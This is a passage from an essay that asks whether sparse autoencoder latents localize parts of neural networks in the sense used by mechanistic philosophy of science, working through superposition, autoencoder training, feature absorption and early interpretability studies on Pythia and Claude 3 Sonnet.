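# Sparse autoencoder features as parts of a neural network: restored localization or a new set of labels

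## Decomposition, localization and why neural networks resisted both

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and since 2023 many researchers have treated those directions as candidate parts of language models and image classifiers. Philosophers of science have a detailed account of what it takes to explain a system by its parts, and neural networks have long been a hard case for it. It is an open question whether the learned directions provide a part for each task, as the account requires, or only a new set of labels for a distributed system.

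### Parts, tasks and the link between them

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, calls a model mechanistic if it identifies a system's components and assigns each one a specific task. Zednik describes a standard example, the nerve impulse, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*. Its parts are sodium and potassium ions and the membrane channels they pass through. Sodium channels open, sodium ions enter, and the cell's voltage rises toward roughly +30 millivolts. Then potassium channels open, potassium ions leave, and the voltage returns to about −70. A formula that fitted the voltage curve without mentioning channels might predict the impulse just as well, but it would not identify the mechanism.

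Researchers looking for a mechanism can start by dividing the system into parts (structural decomposition) or by dividing its activity into subtasks (functional decomposition). Localization joins the two. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* describes it as a "hypothetical identification" of a component operation with the component that carries it out.

Zednik's example of edge detection in vision shows why both halves are necessary. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys and sorted them by what made them respond. Simple cells responded to light at particular places on the retina, complex cells to bars at a particular angle, and hypercomplex cells to bars that spanned their whole receptive field. This structural decomposition left open what each kind of cell contributed to seeing an edge. In 1980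 David Marr and Ellen Hildreth started from the task instead. They showed that a system can find edges by blurring the image with a Gaussian filter and then applying the Laplacian, an operator that sums second derivatives. If *I* is the image and *G* the filter, the edges lie where ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*) passes through zero, which is where brightness changes fastest. They then localized a subtask by showing that two neighbouring simple cells with complementary responses could together detect one such zero-crossing.

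In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the source of most of this vocabulary, Bechtel and Richardson insist that a localization commits the researcher to something in the system actually performing each subtask. They allow that this functional unit may be spread through the system, and that researchers may have to infer its existence from experiments before they can locate it. So running across many neurons does not by itself disqualify a direction in a network's activity as a part.

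The experiments are mostly of two types. In inhibitory studies, researchers remove or suppress a component and look for what is lost; in excitatory studies, they stimulate it and look for a surplus. Interpretability researchers do the same when they ablate a direction in a network or steer with it, and they can misread the results in the same way. Bechtel and Richardson illustrate the mistake with an example from the psychologist R. L. Gregory. Removing a certain resistor from a radio makes the radio hum, but this does not show that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. The hum is a behavior of the damaged radio, and the researcher still has to work out what the resistor contributes to the intact one.

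### Broca, Wernicke and the visual cortex

According to Bechtel and Richardson, mechanistic research often follows a common path, which Bechtel illustrates with examples from the history of brain science. Researchers tend to begin with direct localization, which assigns a whole capacity to a single component. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. Even a correct proposal of this type explains rather little because, as Ylikoski points out, we learn which component produces the effect but still have to ask how it does so.

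Complex localization first divides a capacity into simpler tasks, then assigns those tasks to different parts. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and placed them in different brain areas, whereas many of Broca's readers thought Broca had found the seat of language in general. An account like Wernicke's assumes that processing runs in one direction, with each area passing its result to the next. This assumption suits investigators, who can follow a chain of steps much more easily than a web of mutual influences, but it is often wrong. Early twentieth-century biochemists, for instance, treated cell metabolism as a linear sequence of reactions until the discovery of coenzymes showed how badly they had oversimplified it.

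Researchers then find feedback, which makes the system an integrated one, in which components have distinct tasks but regulate one another. Bechtel's example is the map of the macaque visual system that Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published in 1991. It contains 32 brain regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all possible connections, and the great majority run both ways. Yet different regions still appear to process different things, such as colour, shape or movement. Bechtel concludes that components need only what he calls first-order independence, meaning that they are separate enough for us to say what each one does, even though others modulate how it does it.

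Dense connections alone do not rule out localization in a neural network, since the visual cortex is also densely connected and has distinct parts. Researchers identified those parts by recording in different regions and finding that they responded to different things. If the same test gives muddled results in a neural network, the case for localization is weaker there than in the cortex, even if the network has few connections.

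### Near-decomposability

The usual criterion for whether a system can be described in terms of parts, despite interactions between them, is Herbert Simon's near decomposability. Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, called a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Bechtel and Richardson make this a comparison, requiring that causal interactions within subsystems matter more to the components' properties than interactions between subsystems.

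The table illustrates the comparison with an invented system of four components. Each entry is the immediate change in the row's component when the column's component changes by one unit.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **A2** | 0.70 | – | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **B1** | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.90 |
| **B2** | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 | – |

The large entries fall into two blocks. The average influence is 0.75 within the blocks and 0.025 between them, thirty times smaller. Someone who studied the A components and ignored the B components would make small errors, at least over short periods. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed measuring decomposability by this kind of comparison. Bechtel and Richardson read such a measure as an estimate of how wrong predictions based on decomposition will be.

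The result also depends on how the components are grouped. If A1 is paired with B1 and A2 with B2, the average influence within groups falls to 0.025 and the average between them rises to about 0.39, so the same system no longer looks decomposable. A failure to find parts may therefore mean that the system has none, or that the investigator divided it in the wrong places. If every entry in the table were about 0.4, no grouping of the four components would make the system look decomposable.

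Separateness also keeps the explanation manageable, as Bechtel and Richardson show with an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose a population has two variants of a gene at each of ten positions on its chromosomes. If the positions pass to offspring independently, ten numbers describe the population's genetic state, one frequency for each position. If they are linked, the description must include the frequency of every combination. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so this takes 1,023 independent numbers. Describing every combination would be impractical for a network layer with thousands of interacting neurons.

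Simon gave some reason to expect natural systems to be decomposable. He compared two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted. At each interruption, the one who works with stable subassemblies loses only the subassembly in hand, while the other loses the whole unfinished watch. Simon argued that evolution should likewise favour organisms made of stable subsystems. Richard Levins and Wimsatt replied that parts which evolve together adapt to one another, so a decomposable system may become less decomposable over time. Their reply seems to fit artificial neural networks better than Simon's argument does, because training typically adjusts all of a network's connections at once and no part ever has to work alone. Decomposability is in any case a matter of degree. Schierwagen (2011) describes the accepted view as a continuum from aggregates, which can be completely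 decomposed, to integrated systems, which cannot be decomposed.

### Neurons and distributed representation

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, the analogues of neurons, and of weights that measure the strength of the connections between them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Interpretability researchers simply call the units neurons. Each neuron receives numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

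*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here *b* is a constant the network learns along with the weights, and *f* often just replaces negative totals with zero. The result *a* is the neuron's activation. A network arranges its neurons in layers, and a layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer holds while it processes one image or one token (a word or piece of a word).

Localization would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing, so that a high number in the seventh place of the vector, for example, meant that the image contains a dog. Connectionists, the researchers who from the 1980s used such networks as models of the mind, were interested in distributed representations, in which the network encodes a property as a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Teaching material from the Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science group,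 lists distributed representation among the properties that modellers hope to see emerge from networks of simple units.

Suppose that a layer has three neurons, and that pictures of dogs produce the activation vector (1, 1, 0), pictures of cars (0, 1, 1) and pictures of cheese (1, 0, 1). The first neuron is active for both dogs and cheese. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things with nothing evident in common. No neuron is active for dogs alone, so recording from one neuron at a time does not localize dog recognition. Ablation also fails to localize it. Switching off the second neuron changes the vector for dogs to (1, 0, 0), which is equally close to the original vectors for dogs and cheese, but it also impairs recognition of cars. The structural decomposition gives three neurons and the functional decomposition gives three recognition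 tasks, but they cannot be matched one to one.

Another choice of parts does allow it. Adding the first two activations, subtracting the third and halving the result gives 1 for dogs and 0 for cars and for cheese, and similar sums pick out the other two. Three directions in the space of activations can therefore separate dogs, cars and cheese, which the individual neurons could not do. This may not fully work in real layers, since on the hypothesis of superposition they store more features than they have dimensions, and then no set of weighted sums can separate all of them exactly. Even in the example, the layer is the same under both descriptions. Whether the directions are parts of the layer or only a rearrangement of its numbers depends on what the rest of the network does with them, which the example doesn't specify.

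Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies Bechtel and Richardson's vocabulary directly to networks that people actually use and reaches the same obstacle. He writes that individual neurons perform plain arithmetic, but that looking at them in isolation often doesn't show how they contribute to what the network does, so researchers look for other components. His main example from image recognition, however, is a success. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI analysed a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, worked out the algorithm, and rebuilt it by hand in a fresh network. The original neurons had come to detect curves through training, without anyone designing them to do so.

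Bechtel had already argued in 1997 that trained networks could divide up their work. His best case is a system that Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto built in 1991 from three separate networks and a fourth that selected among their outputs. They trained it to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. During training, one network came to handle location and another, which had an extra internal layer, came to handle identity. This shows that a division of labour can arise without anyone assigning it. But the designers had set the boundaries between the networks beforehand, and the system learned only which network would do which task. The result is therefore little evidence about a single large layer with no such boundaries.

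The evidence from damage is just as contested. Neuropsychologists have often inferred two separate pathways from a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y while another loses Y but keeps X. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues produced the same pattern by damaging a single network. Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation therefore cannot prove that the pathways are wholly separate. He adds that the network shows the pattern because its regions do different things, which would make it a case of weak localization. Both points can be right. If damage to different places has different effects, that is some evidence for a division of labour, but it does not show what each place does.

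### The verdict of 1993

Bechtel and Richardson discuss networks of this type in a chapter near the end of their book, in a part called "Emergent Mechanism". According to the book's table of contents, the chapter opens with a section titled "Dispensing with Modules". Next come a long section on parallel distributed processing, the name under which connectionism became widely known in the 1980s, and a section on gene regulation. The last section is titled "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization".

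Zednik reconstructs the reasoning behind the limit that Bechtel and Richardson draw. Investigators often tell components apart by how strongly they interact, so where interaction is about equally strong everywhere, there may be no principled way to say where one component ends and the next begins. Investigators can still divide the system arbitrarily, but it is then extremely difficult to say what any one piece contributes. Zednik takes Bechtel and Richardson to conclude that such systems can't be explained mechanistically. That is hard to reconcile with their 1993 heading, which drops decomposition and localization but keeps the word "mechanistic". The question is whether an explanation can still be mechanistic when both strategies fail. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero later raised the same question about neuroscience. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory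 strategies in the biological sciences*, they argue that the two strategies define mechanistic explanation, that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both, and that philosophers must therefore either stretch the concept or admit counterexamples to it.

Some philosophers think decomposition was declared a failure too early. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes what it calls holist inferences, which conclude that functional decomposition has failed because parts are sensitive to context and interact in networks. Zednik offers a neural network as a counterexample. Randall Beer simulated an agent with a brain of fourteen neurons, evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Sixteen equations completely describe the agent and its surroundings, but reading them doesn't explain why the agent sweeps from side to side under an object before catching or avoiding it. The system's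 parts interact densely throughout, so by Simon's standard it is not decomposable. Beer nevertheless treated the agent and its brain as one part and the changing positions of agent and object as another. He then worked out what speed the agent would settle at for each fixed input, which let him explain the sweeping and predict how changes to the network would alter the agent's choices.

So a better choice of units can make an explanation possible where the obvious units fail, and knowing all the equations is no substitute for finding those units. But Beer's division treats the neural network as a single component, and explaining how a language model works requires looking inside that component.

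Sparse autoencoders are meant to divide a network internally, along directions that each span many neurons. If each direction carries out its own subtask, and the directions interact weakly enough for researchers to study them one at a time, then decomposition and localization could apply to the networks that Bechtel and Richardson placed outside both. Researchers may revise their choice of parts when a localization fails, but they would still need to justify the switch from neurons to directions, because a revised set of parts isn't necessarily a discovery about the network.

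## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a few active directions

The usual argument for replacing neurons with directions starts from the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, single neurons cannot be the parts, because there are too few of them. Researchers would have to work out the features' directions from activation vectors, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

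### The superposition hypothesis

The hypothesis assumes that features are directions. Suppose a layer has *n* features with directions *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, and an input activates them with strengths *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. The activation vector is then

*x* = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*g*ₙ

so features combine by addition, and a stronger feature contributes more of its direction. Elhage and colleagues expect this because of how networks compute. With its weighted sum, a neuron in the next layer can respond to a direction in one step. Extracting a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers.

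"Toy Models of Superposition" is less certain about how to define a feature. Counting any function of the input seems too broad, while counting only properties that people understand would exclude anything a network has learned that people don't yet understand. The paper loosely settles on a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably reserve a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This also defines the features of an actual network by reference to a larger, imaginary one, which is hard to reconcile with Bechtel and Richardson's requirement that something in the system itself perform the task.

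The hypothesis also assumes that few features are active at once. A layer with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. If there are more, some must overlap, and activity along one looks like faint activity along others. This is called interference. With many dimensions the overlap can be small. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard bound. Among *n* directions of length 1, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))), where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.04. Overlaps of that size do little harm when ten features are active, but they could add up if a thousand were. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spread directions, a single layer can identify exactly which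 features are active if their number is below a limit of the order of √*d*. For random selections of features, the limit rises to the order of *d*/log *n*.

To test whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then rebuild them. The rebuilt values pass through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A network without ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference between them outweighs the benefit. ReLU removes some of that interference. If only feature A is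 active and feature B points the opposite way, B's rebuilt value is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy network, describes an intermediate state in which directions overlap and the network still leaves some features out.

These experiments show that superposition can arise in a network trained only to reconstruct a list of features that researchers specified. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The polysemantic neurons that prompted the hypothesis are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a single on-or-off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only for A,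 the network can predict A with certainty when it fires but must guess among three tokens when it doesn't, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B, even though it contains no cleaner directions for a researcher to recover.

### The autoencoder, step by step

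Researchers observe only the activation vectors *x*, not the directions *g* or the strengths *a*. Even if they knew the directions, infinitely many combinations of strengths for 4,096 features could produce the same 512 numbers. Bricken and colleagues explain that the problem is solvable only because researchers look for a solution in which most strengths are zero. Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover known directions from artificial data. Bricken and colleagues then applied the method to a language model, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

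The encoder gives each latent a score in the same way that a neuron computes its total. Latent *i* has its own list of *d* weights, *e*ᵢ, and a constant, *c*ᵢ, and *e*ᵢ · *x* stands for the weighted sum of the entries of *x*:

*s*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ

A non-linearity then turns the scores into strengths. In the original design this is ReLU:

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *s*ᵢ)

A latent is active when *z*ᵢ is above zero, and the list of all *m* strengths, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, is the code for *x*. From the code, the decoder rebuilds the activation vector. Each latent has a direction *d*ᵢ, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths, along with a constant vector *b*:

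*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower the average of the following loss over a large number of activation vectors:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The difference *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error, and ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is its squared length, the sum of its squared entries. The other term is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty. Researchers choose λ, and a larger λ generally means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. They usually also keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues also use the same weights to detect a feature and to rebuild it, so that *e*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ, while Bricken and colleagues let the two sets of weights differ.

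Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents is not an estimate of how many features the layer has. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons to train dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Large dictionaries may also go partly unused. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents stopped activating when they took no precautions against it.

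Bricken and colleagues made two decisions that bear on whether latents could be parts of the network. They left the rest of the network out of the loss, so a latent's effect on the network's output can serve as independent evidence about that latent. They also avoided more powerful algorithms for finding sparse codes, because these might recover features that the network cannot access. An encoder of the type above works much like an ordinary layer, so if it can extract something from an activation vector, the next layer probably could too.

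### Shrinkage and the later variants

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also penalizes how strongly they activate. If an activation vector has length 1 and lies exactly along one learned direction, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *z* is the value of the corresponding latent. This loss is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of the correct 1.

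Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the *k* largest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it stay the same, and the penalty counts active latents regardless of their strength. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead nest several dictionaries inside one another, for example the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and all 10,000, and add up their reconstruction losses. The early latents must then reconstruct the input on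 their own, which pushes them towards general features and leaves the details to the later ones.

### Three directions in the plane

A layer with two dimensions is enough to show what the penalty does. Suppose it has three features, with directions

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *d*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions each have length 1, lie 120 degrees apart, and sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all three strengths therefore leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. For example, the code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds *d*₁ exactly, and so does (1 + *t*, *t*, *t*) for any positive *t*. The reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, 1 + 3*t*, so it is smallest when *t* is zero. For any point in the plane, if all three strengths are positive, subtracting the smallest from each lowers the penalty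 and leaves at most two latents active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), then have the same activation vector. Only a rule that allows at most two colours at once distinguishes them, and that rule excludes salmon and white. An autoencoder has the same limitation. If the network's three features were active at 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the sparsity penalty would still favour (1, 0, 0), which would be wrong. The activation vector alone doesn't determine which code is correct, so the autoencoder has to rely on the assumption of sparsity to choose one.

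The encoder adds another difficulty because it must find the code in a single step. Let *e*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ, with no constants. For the input *d*₁, the scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into the correct code (1, 0, 0). For *d*₁ + *d*₂, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The correct two latents are active, but at half strength, so the decoder rebuilds only half the vector. No other encoder weights would work for every pair. For latent 1 to have strength 1 whether feature 1 occurs alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, its weights must give zero for both *d*₂ and *d*₃. But *d*₁ = −*d*₂ − *d*₃, so they would also give zero for *d*₁. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the latent would then be active on every input.

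### A fourth direction

The dictionary now gets a fourth direction, *d*₄ = *d*₁ + *d*₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which also has length 1. The table compares the exact codes with the lowest sparsity penalty before and after this addition.

| Activation vector | Code with three directions | Sum of strengths | Code with four directions | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
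| *d*₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| *d*₁ + *d*₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |

When features 1 and 2 were both active, the smaller dictionary used two latents, for a penalty of 2. The larger one uses a single latent, for a penalty of 1, so it seems to have found a new part, although the network has not changed. In the last row, feature 2 is active but latent 2 is not, because latent 4 accounts for everything feature 2 contributes. Latent 2 therefore activates only on inputs where feature 2 occurs without feature 1 or is the stronger of the two.

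The fourth direction even helps with reconstruction. If the directions are again the encoder weights, but JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 replaces ReLU, the input *d*₁ + *d*₂ has scores of 1/2, 1/2, −1 and 1. Only latent 4 passes the threshold, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly, as it does for *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. Training an autoencoder on these four inputs therefore favors learning the combination.

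A dedicated latent also lowers the penalty when the two directions are not 120 degrees apart. If they are at right angles, their sum has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41 instead of 2. In general, if the decoder's constant is zero, no code can have a penalty smaller than the length of the vector it rebuilds, and a single latent that points exactly along the vector reaches this minimum. With unlimited latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one latent for every direction in which an activation vector ever points. Gao and colleagues remark that such an autoencoder could rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent and still be "completely structure-less". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit as one latent per datapoint.

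A dictionary with a limited number of latents can do worse, since a combination may replace a genuine feature. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, makes this argument in general terms, and the example in the plane allows a rough calculation. Suppose the dictionary has three latents, λ is 0.1, and feature 3 only occurs alone. Replacing *d*₃ with *d*₄ lowers the loss by 0.1 each time features 1 and 2 occur together. It raises the loss from 0.1 to 1 each time feature 3 occurs, because the autoencoder then rebuilds nothing. Ignoring shrinkage, the replacement lowers the average loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than nine times as often as feature 3 occurs.

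Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for this effect in toy networks with two hidden dimensions. Their data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one feature from each set. The autoencoders mostly learned pairs, the equivalent of "red triangle", across a wide range of training settings. The test is debatable because, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge, features that never occur alone may not be the natural units of the data. They therefore trained other autoencoders on data in which three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, and these found the individual features more often, but not reliably. An additional penalty on overlap between directions, which Till had proposed, did not help in this small model.

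Changes to the training can reduce the problem. Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data in which specific features occur only together with a general one, just as every comma is a punctuation mark. In a standard autoencoder, the general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, much like latent 2 in the table, whereas a nested dictionary recovered both the general and the specific features. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in every training run. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK autoencoders mix correlated features if the number of active latents is too low and also learn mixtures if it is too high, and that it is too low in most autoencoders in common use.

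Latent 4 is not necessarily a mistake, however. The next layer receives the same two numbers, 0.5 and about 0.87, with either code. If later neurons respond to the combination as a unit, the way a network might respond to "red triangle" as a road sign, *d*₄ could be the better choice of part. If they respond to features 1 and 2 separately, *d*₄ is only a shorter description. The loss does not show which is the case.

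### What the method assumes and what it discovers

*A is for Absorption* (2024) says that if features are directions and few are active at a time, sparse autoencoders should be able to recover them. The example in the plane met both conditions, but the larger dictionary still merged two features. Recovery therefore also requires that features not occur together so often that the autoencoder does better by using a latent for their combination. Researchers disagree about how far real networks meet the first condition, that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. They find good support for the weak claim and report that the strong one is false for some models. An autoencoder trained on such a model will still return directions, because it can only represent activations in terms of directions.

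Within these assumptions, the data can determine which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose the activation vectors in the plane are *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, in equal numbers. A dictionary with those directions rebuilds each vector with a penalty of 1. If the dictionary is rotated by 60 degrees, each vector needs two latents and the penalty is 2. The loss is therefore lower for the directions that match the data, and different data would have led to different directions. If the vectors were instead spread evenly around the circle, every rotation would do equally well, and the directions learned would depend on the random starting point. So when an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activation vectors well from a few latents at a time, this reflects how those vectors are arranged, at least on the data that the researchers used.

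A trained dictionary describes a network's activations but does not yet establish a fact about a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the weights and non-linearities perform the computation. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, the dictionary is a proposal for a structural decomposition, with no tasks assigned to its components. A latent that is active on pictures of dogs may be involved in recognizing dogs, or it may respond to something else that the network computes from the same pictures. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

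## What the studies of 2023 and 2024 localized

Researchers can test whether latents are more than a convenient description by checking what makes a latent active and what changes when they alter it. Most of the early evidence comes from five studies published between September 2023 and August 2024, which extended the method from very small language models to commercial ones. These studies often call latents "features", although whether latents are features is the question being tested.

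### Small models in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. Like most current language models, both are transformers. Each layer takes a vector called the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. This vector has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. The dictionaries in the main comparison had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, and training a dictionary took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

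To judge interpretability, they used an automated procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a latent is strongly active and describes what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predictions and its real activity. Scores varied widely within one dictionary. A latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description did not help GPT-3.5 predict its activity.

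Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (directions along which activations vary most) and independent component analysis (directions whose activity is statistically independent). The latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. Latents in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not use, but the study did not test this.

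The dictionaries also lost a good deal of information that the network was using. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

They report the number of active latents as a curve because it depends on the sparsity penalty. As they weakened the penalty, reconstruction improved smoothly, without suddenly levelling off. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into sparse parts. If a layer contained a fixed set of features, the curve might have bent where the dictionary had captured them.

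Dead latents, which never or almost never activate, were a problem mainly in the sublayers that contain the neurons. In dictionaries there with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score. In the residual stream, dictionaries could have at least four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions before dead latents began to appear.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the word "localise" for one of their results. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right continuation is "Bob". They then ran a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the strengths of the latents, and copied some of those strengths into the original run. If *z*ⱼ is a latent's strength on the original sentence and *z̄*ⱼ its strength on the altered one, the edited activation vector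 is

*x*′ = *x* + Σ (*z̄*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)*d*ⱼ

where the sum covers only the latents chosen for editing. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the altered sentence. In layer 11, editing latents achieved a given shift with fewer directions and smaller changes than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. So the behavior depends on relatively few latents. The experiment does not show what any of them contributes, because the algorithm that selected them looked only at their effect on the answer.

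### One latent in detail

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a simpler network, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and examined individual latents much more closely. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. While training this dictionary, they periodically reset latents that had stopped activating, pointing them at activation vectors that the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

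They wanted a decomposition in which people could say when each latent is active and how it affects later computation, and in which these two accounts agreed. They also wanted the latents together to explain a significant part of what the layer does. These conditions come close to requiring that each latent be a part with a task, because a latent that only tracked some property of the text would fail the condition about effects.

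The most thorough example in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) is a latent for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script's share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The latent failed to activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent was active. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a separate estimate of whether the text was in Arabic script.

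In a one-layer model, little computation remains between the latents and the output, so Bricken and colleagues could estimate a latent's effect almost directly from the weights. The Arabic latent mainly raised the scores of tokens used to write Arabic characters. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained without using the model's output, so these effects are better evidence that the network uses the direction than the latent's activation pattern is.

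No single neuron could have replaced the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons. Bricken and colleagues therefore presented the study as evidence that there are better units of analysis than neurons. They acknowledged that they chose the latents for their detailed tests because those were easy to check. They used other methods to argue that a typical latent is also interpretable, and claimed only that the dictionary explains a "non-trivial portion" of the layer.

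### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Neither earlier study had shown that the method would work on a large commercial model. The team trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in the reconstruction error, which no latent describes.

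The table gives the size of each dictionary and the share of its latents that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column shows how finely each dictionary divided a single topic.

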